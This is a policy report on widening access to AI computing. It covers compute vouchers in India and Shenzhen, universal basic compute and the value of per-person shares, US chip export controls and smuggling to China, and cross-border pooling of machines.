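Singh's interviewees also disagree about who should benefit. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY wants to allocate by merit, concentrating subsidised GPUs on a few strong groups, because scale matters so much in training frontier models. Subbarao would begin closer to equal shares, with small, easily obtained awards for researchers in safety and Indian languages, and give start-ups more as they show results. The usage data support Subbarao's approach for now. Most of the chips are idle, so small awards need not take anything from the large projects, though the idle chips may be the less powerful ones.

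Fraud is a risk when the government pays half of a private bill. A cloud company and a customer could sign a contract for 2 million yuan of computing that nobody needs. The city would pay 1 million, the cloud company would secretly return the customer's 1 million, and the two would share the city's money.

Shenzhen prohibits ownership links between supplier and user, but two unrelated companies can still collude. Its usage logs make an entirely fictitious contract harder to hide, but colluding companies could still run pointless jobs on idle chips for little more than the cost of electricity. The requirement to show the results of training is therefore a useful extra check, if the inspectors know enough to recognise a worthless model.

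No published case of this kind seems to involve compute vouchers. The Shenzhen Audit Bureau's August 2026 report on the city's finances doesn't mention the scheme, but this is weak evidence that the scheme is free of abuse, because the auditors examined only selected programmes. Other Chinese subsidies give some reason for concern. Caixin's *Widespread Abuse Found in China's Consumer Goods Subsidies* (2025) reports that local audits found millions of yuan in improper claims. But those subsidies covered a huge number of ordinary purchases, and officials can check a few hundred compute contracts much more closely.

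Shenzhen could use its own records to study the benefits of its vouchers. Companies just under a year old can get 60 percent of their computing bill covered, while those just over a year old can get 50 percent. Comparing the two groups would show whether a more generous voucher leads to more computing or mainly pays for computing that companies would have bought anyway. It wouldn't show the effect of having a voucher at all. To measure that, the city could draw lots among eligible applicants in years when there isn't enough money for all of them.

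### Who checks the user

A voucher divides responsibility for the user between the government that pays and the cloud company that runs the chips. Officials usually learn who the applicant is and what it plans to do. The company can see how much computing the customer uses and may have some idea of the purpose, but it earns money by keeping its chips in use.

Most government checks are meant to protect public money. Shenzhen's 2026 checklist for voucher applications covers whether the applicant is a legal entity in the city, whether it is banned from receiving public funds and whether it has claimed another subsidy for the same project. The contract must describe the training, but the checklist doesn't cover whether the resulting model could be dangerous. Beijing E-Town's platform automatically checks a company's credit record. Canada runs credit checks too, and ISED's *Application Guide*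 asks for the names, residency and affiliations of the applicant's directors. These details could reveal a worrying connection, but they reveal little about what the company's engineers will run.

Shenzhen requires suppliers to provide official approvals for work that needs an ethics review or raises safety concerns. But under its redemption rules, suppliers submit these documents when they claim payment, after the computing has finished. If a project lacked approval, the city could refuse to pay but couldn't undo the training. Requiring the same documents before issuing a voucher would be safer and add hardly any paperwork.

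Governments could also require approved suppliers to run know-your-customer checks, which verify who a user is before service begins. A supplier has a strong reason to comply if half of its payment depends on doing so. However, the requirement covers only subsidised computing, so an applicant who fails the check can still try to rent the same chips at full price.

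## Universal basic compute

Universal basic compute would give every person a share of AI computing capacity, whatever they planned to do with it, whereas most vouchers go to organisations that already have a project and can pay part of the bill. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested the idea on the All-In podcast in May 2024 as a possible alternative to universal basic income (a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone). According to the transcript in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*, everybody would get "a slice of GPT-7's compute" (GPT-7 stood for a future OpenAI model) and could use it, resell it or donate it to somebody doing cancer research. Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* quotes his explanation: "You own like part of the productivity."

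TechSpot reported that Altman gave no further details. He did not say how large the slice would be, who would pay for it, or whether it would go to one country's citizens or to everyone in the world.

### From a slice of compute to collective ownership

Altman had earlier favored cash payments, and he funded one of the largest trials of them. Weeks reports in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* that 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week and spent more on healthcare and education. Their well-being improved at first, but the improvement had faded by the second year.

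After the 2024 podcast, Altman moved towards ownership. *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (Rajan, 2026) reports that he told another podcaster, Theo Von, that he would want "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates". In an interview on April 30, 2026, he said he no longer believed in basic income as strongly as he once did, though a fixed payment could still be useful, according to Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*. He now prefers "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else", as Weeks quotes him.

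Owning equity is very different from owning compute, because a shareholder has a claim on a company's profits but no right to use its chips. In its April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI proposes a public wealth fund, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). OpenAI separately argues that people need access to AI to take part in the economy, much as they need literacy or electricity, according to The Decoder.

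Altman's phrase could therefore mean a quota of model use, a claim on hardware time or a share of the income from compute.

### What an equal share would come to

Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that total computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year, while Emberson's longer-run figure is 3.3-fold. Allowing three months for installation, those rates imply that between 41 and 49 million H100-equivalents will be running at the end of 2026. Taking 45 million, an equal share for everyone in the world would be

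45 million chips × 24 hours ÷ 8.3 billion people ≈ 0.13 GPU-hours per person per day

That is about 8 minutes a day on one H100, or 4 hours a month. Most of the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so the true figure could be anywhere from 5 to 12 minutes a day. The 8-minute figure also assumes that nobody reserves chips for training models or choosing advertisements.

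To convert the share to money, we need a price per GPU-hour. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which must therefore have been about $17 billion. Its fleet grew from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents during 2025. If it averaged about a million, OpenAI paid roughly $2 per GPU-hour. At that price, each person's share is worth 26 cents a day, about $8 a month or $95 a year. (A price 30 percent higher, in line with the rise reported earlier in 2026, would make it 34 cents a day.)

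The share looks larger when measured in model use. Models read and write text in tokens, which are pieces usually a little shorter than a word. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up about 40 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, could produce with Kimi K2.6, then the most capable open-weight model. Scaled to 8 minutes of an H100, the estimate comes to about 1,200 requests a day if each includes a dozen pages for the model to read, but only about 30 if each includes 128,000 tokens, as some long tasks for AI agents do. Both figures assume that older chips produce as many tokens relative to their speed as Blackwells do, which is generous.

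The 26 cents would buy far less model use at retail than the hardware itself could produce. At spring 2026 prices, it would buy about 22,000 tokens of output from Kimi K2.6, or about 4,000 from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The hardware could produce about 350,000 tokens from Kimi for requests of medium length. The comparison is rough, but retail prices also have to cover suppliers' idle chips, other costs and profit. A government that gave out model use could therefore get much more for its money if it rented chips and ran an open-weight model itself.

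The amount of compute available per person will grow. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that chips produced from 2025 to 2027, running the best current models nonstop, could provide as many hours of work as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Divided equally, that is between 40 minutes and 3 hours 20 minutes of an agent's work per person per week. With a model that needs less compute, each person would have nearly a full-time agent.

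The result also depends heavily on who counts as "everyone". The United States has received 72 percent of the AI compute shipped since 2022. If Americans split their country's compute equally among themselves, each would get about 2.3 GPU-hours a day, worth roughly $1,660 a year. People elsewhere would each get just over 2 GPU-minutes a day.

### What happens as prices change

Suppose everyone gets a million tokens a month, worth $12 today, and the price halves every year. After three years the monthly quota is worth $1.50, although it still covers as many questions. In March 2026, Altman predicted that companies would sell intelligence like water or electricity in a "forever deflationary world" (Fortune, 2026). If he is right, a fixed quota of tokens would be a poor thing to save or sell. Its value would fall even faster if it covered only one model, because few people would pay much for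 GPT-7 once GPT-8 was available.

A fixed number of hardware hours holds its value better. Li finds that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could run about 1.8 times as many agents. The price of an hour could also rise. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for tokens seemed to be growing about tenfold a year, and supply only 3.4-fold.

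Altman's word "slice" suggests a percentage, which would be more valuable than either. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total stock of computing power grows 2.6-fold in a year, the number of hours in each person's slice does too, and the slice gains value unless the price per hour falls by more than 62 percent.

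An income share depends on profits. The $95 a year is what the chips would rent for per person, and their owners have to pay for hardware, electricity and staff from that rent. If they kept a quarter of it as profit, an equal share of all the profit would be about $24 a year.

It also matters which company's profits people share. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, model an economy in which AI can do every essential task. Software becomes abundant while chips and robots remain scarce, so nearly all income eventually goes to whoever owns them. If that's right, a claim on data centres would be worth far more in the long run than a claim on a model's earnings. The result is theoretical and is of little use for predicting the next few years, when a company with the best model may earn a great deal.

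### Who sets the terms

The provider has the most power over a quota of model use. It can lower the limits, forbid some uses or switch people to a smaller model while still delivering the promised number of requests. Developers were already complaining about rate limits and blocked outside tools in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Epoch AI expects a compute shortage would push everyday users towards smaller, cheaper models, but also expects those models to catch up quickly with today's best.

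Hardware time gives people more freedom in principle, but one person's share is awkward to use. Kimi K2.6's parameters take up about 500 gigabytes in the compressed form Epoch AI assumes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Holding the model in memory therefore takes at least seven chips, and a month's share would last about 34 minutes on seven. Most people would have to pool their hours or let a company do it for them, which would let the company set the terms.

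With an income share, a company can affect how much people receive through the profit it reports. If it spends all its revenue on new data centres, it may have no profit to distribute for years. Company shares that people can hold or sell would protect them better than a promise of dividends, since the share price should reflect future profits.

### Why a resellable quota is close to cash

Take someone who wants one GPU-hour a month. Suppose she gets either four hours or $8, which are worth the same when an hour costs $2. After getting her one hour, she has this much money left:

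| Price per GPU-hour | Four hours, resale allowed | Four hours, no resale | $8 in cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $3 | $0 | $7 |
| $2 | $6 | $0 | $6 |
| $4 | $12 | $0 | $4 |

At $2, the resellable quota and the cash leave the recipient in the same position. At other prices, the quota amounts to cash plus a bet that compute will get more expensive. Resale would involve fees, so the quota would usually be worth slightly less than this.

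A universal grant of compute might help people who lose work to AI, but only in some circumstances. If companies replace workers while compute stays scarce, its price rises just when people need the money. If AI replaces workers because it has become extremely cheap, the price of compute may fall along with their wages. In that case, a percentage share of all compute would do better than a fixed number of hours, because the share contains more hours as the total supply grows.

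If nearly everyone sold their share, the buyers would mostly be the companies that use the chips now. The chips would go on running the same models, but the rent would go to the public instead of the owners. Economically, this is a tax on owning AI chips, with the proceeds paid out in cash. If a government took all the rent, no one would build data centres. Taking 10 percent of it would give each person in the world about $9.50 a year.

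### Basic income and basic capital

These sums are small beside the usual proposals for basic income. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) uses a basic income equal to 11 percent of national output as a demanding benchmark. With world output at roughly $120 trillion, the same share would provide about $1,600 per person a year. Renting out every AI chip in the world would raise about 6 percent of that amount.

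The schemes also differ in who controls the machines. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Trammell and Ho (2026) imagine a future in which AI and robots could do most jobs. They rank schemes by how much control citizens would have over capital, meaning the companies and machines that earn the income. Under basic income, people have control only through their votes as citizens. Under a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares on their behalf and can also vote as a shareholder. Under universal basic capital, people own the shares themselves and keep them even if the company moves abroad. The scheme that gives citizens the most control would provide each person with a device that could switch some of the machines off.

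A quota of model use ranks near the bottom of this scale, because its holders are customers. Hardware time could rank much higher if people were allowed to leave their chips idle, since a large group could then withhold computing power as strikers withhold labour. But an operator would probably reassign unused hours, which would remove this power. An income share could be a basic income, a wealth fund or basic capital, depending on who owns the underlying assets.

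Control matters if we doubt that governments will keep paying. Trammell and Ho describe the worry that democracy and the welfare state grew partly because elites needed workers, and may not survive once elites no longer need them. They also point out that rich countries already make large transfers to elderly and disabled people whose labour employers don't value highly, which is a good reason for optimism. People who find this reassuring will probably prefer cash, while those who don't should want shares or a strong claim on hardware, and would gain little security from a quota that a company can change.

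Even then, a government could give people cash and let them buy shares. Trammell and Ho give three reasons it might hand out capital directly instead: people may save too little, concentrated ownership may endanger everyone else, and the state may be able to invest more cheaply. The second is the best reason for distributing compute in particular. But it supports wide ownership of chips, which neither a quota nor a freely resellable claim would secure for long.

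Growiec and colleagues argue that people must not be able to transfer or accumulate their holdings of basic capital, because the shares would end up with the rich again and the policy would lose its effect on inequality. For compute, a sensible compromise would let people sell this month's hours but not their right to future ones. Governments often have a similar rule for pensions, which people can spend but can't sign away.

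Politicians have shown more interest in basic capital than in basic compute. MATR's *Elon Musk Giving Out SpaceX Shares As ‘Universal Basic Income’* (2026) reports growing support for basic capital on both sides of American politics. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested a more conventional basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. He would fund it by taxing AI companies or capital gains, according to Hogg's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026).

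### Dependence, skills and taxes

Weeks objects that a compute allowance turns citizens into customers. People who think a public benefit is too small can vote for someone who will raise it, but they have no vote over a company's terms of service. *Sam Altman Absolutely Hates the Idea of People Running Their Own AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Altman said in October 2026 that it made no sense for people to run AI models on their own machines. Everyone's share would then presumably stay in a company's data centre, which adds to Weeks's concern.

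A government could reduce this dependence by writing the entitlement into law and letting people spend it with any of several suppliers. That would work for general model use or hardware time, but not for a slice of GPT-7, which only OpenAI could supply or license. Critics also doubt that OpenAI wants a public alternative. Tech Policy Press points out that it lobbied against an earlier California safety bill that included a public computing cluster, though it may have objected to state regulation rather than to the cluster.

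Another objection is that compute does little for people who lack the skills or devices to use it. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues that the lasting scarcity will be the capacity to integrate AI into real work, which spending on compute can't buy. India's idle GPUs also support this objection. It applies mainly to hardware time, since anyone who can type or speak can use a chatbot. People can also sell compute they can't use, which partly answers the objection.

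Weeks also objects that people can't pay rent with compute, and that taxation already exists as a way to share AI's gains. Letting people resell their compute answers the first objection but not the second, because supplying the compute also requires a tax. If the government buys it, the money comes from taxes, and if the law makes companies give it away, that is a tax collected in compute. OpenAI's own paper calls for higher capital gains taxes and a tax on automated labour, so even OpenAI doesn't present shared ownership as a complete substitute for taxation.

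Defenders of basic capital can reply that spreading ownership early could spare governments from imposing very high taxes on capital later, when owners might move it abroad. Growiec and colleagues cite this argument, which supports giving people shares but does little to support a monthly quota.

Cash also has much better evidence. Weeks describes a trial in Stockton, California, that paid 125 residents $500 a month. In the first year, full-time employment among them rose more than twice as fast as in a comparison group. There seems to be no similar trial of a compute allowance. The $500 payment is also about 60 times the monthly value of an equal share of the world's compute.

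### The resale dilemma

Poor people would get most of their benefit from universal basic compute by reselling it. Someone with no use for four GPU-hours a month could sell them for $8, but would get nothing from them if the rules banned resale. People with well-paid technical jobs would lose much less from a ban because they could use the hours themselves.

Resale also lets buyers pool quotas. A research group that wanted a million GPU-hours could buy or receive one month's share from each of 250,000 people, the kind of use Altman had in mind when he mentioned cancer research. An attacker needs far less, since the Firefox attacks that Bogaart and colleagues described cost about $1,000 each, or one month's share from about 125 people.

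An attacker with $1,000 could buy compute openly, so pooling other people's quotas would mainly help the attacker avoid detection. If the sellers handed over their logins, the supplier would see 125 ordinary people each making a few requests, perhaps none of whom would look suspicious. If the supplier closed the accounts, the sellers would lose their benefit while the buyer moved on to others. If the quotas were for hardware time, the supplier might not even see the requests. An income share avoids the problem because nobody receives any access to sell.

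Banning the resale of compute quotas wouldn't necessarily stop it. People who can't use their quota would still have a reason to sell their passwords cheaply, and honest buyers would mostly go to legal suppliers. The illegal market might therefore be smaller than an open one but have a higher proportion of dangerous customers.

A better rule would ban private transfers of access but let people sell unused hours back to a public agency. The agency would pay close to the market price and resell the hours in bulk to customers whose identities it had checked. People could still donate hours through the agency to a named hospital or university. The agency would have to set its price by auction or follow prices in the ordinary rental market, because as the only buyer it could otherwise pay people far too little.

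Most people would probably take the money rather than the computing time, which would make the scheme a small basic income linked to the price of compute. A government could do this more simply by taxing chip owners, paying everyone in cash and offering compute only to those who ask for it.

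## Sharing compute between countries

Altman never said whether a universal share of compute would extend across national borders. This matters a lot because most of the world's AI chips are in one country.

### Where the chips are

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the United States has received 72 percent of the AI compute shipped since 2022. China has about 10 percent, including the chips it makes itself, and all other countries have the remaining 18 percent or so. These estimates date from October 2026 and rely mainly on customs records, which are useful because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so most cross a border to reach their buyers.

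The American share is still growing. It reached 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. The report also gives China's share as about 18 percent by number of chips. The average chip in China is therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

Customs records don't reliably capture smuggling, which Epoch AI estimates separately. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, but the true number could be as low as 290,000 or as high as 1.6 million. The median implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of the 20 million that chipmakers had sold worldwide. The two estimates are therefore consistent, though both come from Epoch AI.

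Counts of AI compute by owner differ from counts by location. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) covers both location and ownership across the whole AI supply chain, from raw materials to finished models. Swiss companies have nine recorded positions in that chain, but Swiss territory hosts only one. Vietnam has one position for its companies and four on its territory. Neither kind of position guarantees that a government has control. A government can tax a data centre on its soil or cut off the electricity, but a foreign owner may still decide who uses the chips.

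Data centres in general are spread more evenly than AI chips. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put total capacity at 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China. The rest of Asia and the Pacific has about 15, Europe, the Middle East and Africa together have 14, and Latin America has 2. China therefore has about 22 percent of the world's data-centre capacity but only a tenth of its AI compute. (Published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15, so this comparison is rough.)

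### The largest Chinese and American sites

In November 2026, Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, compared one of China's largest AI data centres with the largest in the world. Huawei, China's leading AI chip developer, runs the Chinese site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. The American one is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei doesn't publish how many chips it has at Horinger, so Cottier and Bye estimated the number in four steps:

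1. They identified the cooling units in satellite images and worked out how much heat the units could remove. That gave 286 megawatts of power for computers across four buildings. They left out one zone because it had too little cooling for AI chips.
2. They looked for signs that the buildings were running, such as water vapour above a cooling tower and blurred fan blades. Three of the four seemed to be in use.
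3. They used Huawei's estimated sales to judge which chips were inside, allowing four months between sale and installation. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.
4. They converted these to H100-equivalents, counting each 910C as 0.76.

Horinger has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has about 14 times the central estimate. Errors in the Horinger estimate can't explain the gap, since even the top of the range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2. Two other Chinese sites probably match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

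A country can serve many users from scattered smaller sites, so this comparison exaggerates China's disadvantage in running models. The comparison is more relevant to the largest training runs, which need huge numbers of closely connected chips.

### Export rules as rationing

When a government requires a licence to export chips, it decides which foreign buyers can get them. The United States can do this for most of the world because American companies design most advanced AI chips. Since 2022 it has restricted sales of the best ones to China and other "countries of concern" (Tavenner 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*). CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the real target is advanced AI rather than the chip industry. On that view, the rules are meant to cause a shortage of compute in China.

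In January 2025 the US Commerce Department extended the rationing to nearly every country. Its rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, sorted them into three groups:

| Group | Examples | Limit on advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 allies | Britain, Germany, Japan | Almost none |
| Most other countries | Brazil, India, Malaysia, Poland | About 50,000 H100s per country for 2025 to 2027, with exceptions |
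| Countries under a US arms embargo | China, Iran, Russia | Close to a complete ban |

Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer didn't count towards a country's cap. A government could double its cap by signing a security agreement with the United States. Large cloud companies from the top group could get general approval to build in middle-group countries, but they had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI compute in top-group countries and no more than 7 percent in any single country outside that group.

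One aim was to close a gap in the earlier rules. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel points out that Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was a top customer of Oracle and Google. Data centre capacity was also growing quickly in countries where the US had less influence, and Malaysia alone had added about three gigawatts in a few years.

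The caps would have mattered most to middle-income countries with big plans. At $30,000 a chip, 50,000 chips cost $1.5 billion, far more than the poorest countries were likely to spend. But India has gathered more than 38,000 GPUs for its public programme alone, though many are less powerful than an H100. The rule also split the European Union, with ten members in the top group and 17 in the middle one.

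The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to comply. It said the rule would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Because the caps never took effect, nobody knows how well they would have worked.

Individual deals have partly replaced the old rule's caps. In November 2025 the department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or the equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so each company could buy more computing power than the old rule's basic cap allowed for a whole country. Such bargaining favors rich countries with something to offer Washington, whereas a published cap at least told every country in the group what it could expect.

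### Sales, smuggling and renting in late 2026

The United States has loosened its rules for China too. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing proposed sales of the H200, which is as fast as the H100 and has more memory, case by case. Now the Chinese government is holding back some of the supply. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to go to the mainland. Beijing had let some in but hadn't approved large-scale imports. The stored chips would provide about seven times as much computing power as Horinger.

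Smuggling also weakens the controls. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Some may have gone through Malaysia. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in those two years, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap suggests smuggling but doesn't prove it, because countries often record the same trade differently. American policymakers are considering ways to verify where chips are, which would help to find smuggled chips but wouldn't show who is using the chips that weren't smuggled.

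Remote use is the larger gap. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, circulating in May 2026, points out that no customer caps apply to chips rented through the cloud, even Nvidia's newest. Cloud companies don't publish how much of their compute Chinese customers use, so China's 10 percent share could be well below what its companies can use. Suppliers do keep some control over rented chips because they can close a customer's account, but they can't recover smuggled ones.

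Countries that want an alternative to American chips have few options. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeds supply. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

### Do the controls protect everyone or entrench the leaders?

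Supporters of the controls argue that they keep a rival from building more powerful AI, including for military use. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would more than double China's stock of about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. So the controls probably restrict how much compute China has.

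The council overstates the gap when it adds that Huawei wouldn't reach half of Nvidia's output by 2027 even if it made a hundred times as many chips. If Huawei produces anything close to 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia, a hundredfold increase would take it well past Nvidia.

It is harder to show that restricting China protects everyone else, because that depends on whether the leading countries use their advantage responsibly and share the benefits. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies should build AI infrastructure together and describes "a narrow window to pull ahead". A country outside the coalition could reasonably ask how it would benefit.

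Critics are right that the controls entrench the American lead over China, as intended. Their case is weaker when they blame export rules for the shortage of compute in poor countries. In the year after the government withdrew the caps, most countries were freer to buy chips than the rule would have allowed, yet the American share of new compute rose to 78 percent. Money, electricity and demand from large technology companies explain that better than licensing does. Ending the controls on China could make chips more expensive for poor countries in the short run, because they would compete with more Chinese buyers.

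### Pooling machines across borders

Countries that can't afford a large machine can buy one together. The most developed example is the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which also supports Europe's AI Factories. EuroHPC paid about half the cost of its LUMI supercomputer in Finland and allocates half the computing time to researchers across its member countries. A group of mostly northern European countries paid the rest and divides the other half of the time roughly in proportion to what each contributed. A small country can therefore use a machine it couldn't have bought alone, and its researchers can also compete for EuroHPC's half.

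This is harder to copy where every member is poor. Garrido-Merchán takes from the economist Elinor Ostrom's studies of shared resources the principle that what members take should bear some relation to what they put in. But the countries that most need compute can contribute the least money. They could instead supply cheap electricity, land, staff or local-language data, or someone outside the pool could pay their share.

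Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a July 2026 study from the United Nations University, recommend outside funding. Digital public goods are open software, data and other digital resources that meet certain safeguards and support development. The study asks when an AI system should qualify as one. Openness isn't enough, because an institution can download a free model and still have nothing to run it on. The study therefore proposes a compute strategy with four parts:

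- public computing facilities, based on pools such as EuroHPC and NAIRR, with an explicit duty to serve developing countries
- funding from development banks and donors to help institutions in low- and middle-income countries adapt and use open AI systems
- tiered access that puts public-interest uses first, with published eligibility rules and independent review
- open standards, portable software and contracts that protect users' data and models, so that users can change suppliers.

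Independent review matters more when countries share computing power than when one country runs its own pool. The country that hosts the computers may favour its own researchers, and a donor country may favour projects that suit its foreign policy. Reviewers from several countries would make both kinds of favouritism harder.

The evidence for the proposal is thin. Stinckwich and colleagues chose experts to interview and then surveyed 37 people, which is enough to find problems but not to measure demand for compute. The Asian Development Bank funded the study, so the recommendation that development banks pay isn't fully independent, though the bank doesn't necessarily endorse it. The study also leaves open how large the pool should be.

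Development banks usually finance things that last for decades, such as dams and power lines. AI chips may be outdated in five years, so a country that borrowed for 20 years to buy them would still be repaying the loan long after it had replaced them. A bank could instead lend for the data center's building and electricity supply, and use grants to pay for the chips or rented GPU-hours.

### Pledges and delivered capacity

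Europe's pool is already working. Besides LUMI, it includes JUPITER in Germany, which opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Most of the international commitments to poorer countries still haven't been fulfilled, and many aren't for compute.

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, governments, foundations and companies launched Current AI, a fund for public-interest AI, with $400 million in initial commitments. The fund focuses more on data and open tools than on chips. The New Delhi summit in February 2026 produced the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which encourages wider access to AI resources but is voluntary and includes no guaranteed amount of computing time.

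UN Secretary-General António Guterres called in New Delhi for a $3 billion global fund to help developing countries with skills, data and affordable computing. If the fund raised the full amount and spent it all on compute at $2 per GPU-hour, it would buy 1.5 billion hours, or the use of about 170,000 H100s for a year. That would be more than 30 times Isambard-AI's annual capacity, but less than half a percent of the AI compute running worldwide. The fund would buy much less compute each year if it spread the money over several years and also paid for skills training and data.

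It is also unclear who would run such a programme. Stinckwich and colleagues found that no single UN institution is responsible for AI as a public good. Experts from developing countries mostly wanted the UN to set common standards that countries could adapt, while those from richer countries preferred to start with local experiments. The difference makes sense because countries that depend on foreign suppliers have less power to negotiate terms on their own.

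### Hardware or cheap use of models

People in nearly 150 countries already use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026), although the United States and China control most of the infrastructure. Model use can therefore spread without local hardware. A clinic or school needs answers from a model, so access to an existing one would help it sooner than GPU-hours would. Training a large language model can cost $300 million to $400 million, by Stinckwich and colleagues' figures. At $2 per GPU-hour, that equals three to four years of Isambard-AI's full capacity. Few poor countries should spend their money on training one.

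However, companies have little reason to improve their models for people who can't pay much. One official from a developing country told the researchers that Pacific Island languages with a few thousand speakers have "basically no market value". Someone has to collect data in those languages and adapt a model to them, which takes some computing time but far less than training a model from scratch. Other interviewees worried that relying on imported systems would leave countries with fewer skills of their own.

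A supplier or its government can also cut off a country that only buys access to compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* argues that foreign governments will "think twice" about restricting a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's compute. That may be true of Europe, but a small country could buy every chip it can afford and still have no leverage. Only a large regional pool could offer this protection, and even that pool would need to buy its chips from abroad.

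For many regions, the best first step is probably a shared data centre that runs open-weight models for its members and sets aside some hours for adapting them. Based on the earlier estimates for Kimi K2.6, renting chips could produce about 16 times as many tokens as the same money would buy at retail prices. A regional centre would then break even if its chips did useful work only about 6 percent of the time. The true break-even point is higher because the centre would also have to pay engineers and support staff, but the margin is large.

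Members would still need people who can judge whether a model works in their own hospitals and languages. Stinckwich and colleagues recommend regional evaluation centres and training for the officials who buy AI systems, and they treat this ability as a condition for adopting AI at all. It would also help a country that buys all its access to models from abroad, so donors can start funding it before anyone decides where the chips should go.

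## When wider access raises risk and when it lowers it

Sharing compute more widely gives more people the AI capabilities that come with it. But those capabilities spread even without shared compute, because training a model to a given standard gets cheaper every year. The extra risk from a public programme therefore comes from what recipients can do with an award that they couldn't have done without it.

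### Cheaper training has two effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how an ability spreads from the few developers who first have it to many others. Training costs fall because chips do more operations per dollar and because better algorithms need fewer operations. Pilz and colleagues combine these in one formula:

p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

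Here i is the money spent on training compute, fₕ converts it into operations, and fₐ converts the operations into the model's performance, p. As both functions improve over time, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys better performance, so whoever spends the most tends to reach new abilities first (the performance effect).

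Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that operations per dollar doubled about every two years, while the operations needed to classify images to a fixed accuracy halved every nine months. Together, these would cut costs about 3.6-fold a year. (The price of training one image classifier fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, which is about 3.8-fold a year.)

Suppose an ability first appears in a model that costs $100 million to train, and costs fall at that rate. A company with $1 million could train a model with the same ability after about 3.6 years, and a laboratory with $10,000 could do so after about 7.2 years. But by the time the company catches up, the original developer's $100 million buys what would have cost $10 billion at the start. Leading developers have also been raising their budgets. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million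 in 2023.

If this is right, the largest developers will usually be the first to have a dangerous ability, and everyone else will have some time to prepare before it spreads. Meanwhile, those developers could use their better models for defence. Their advantage will be smaller if performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and further progress has hardly mattered. If some kind of attack has a similar ceiling, attackers will eventually have models about as good at it as the defenders' models, although a rich defender could still run more copies.

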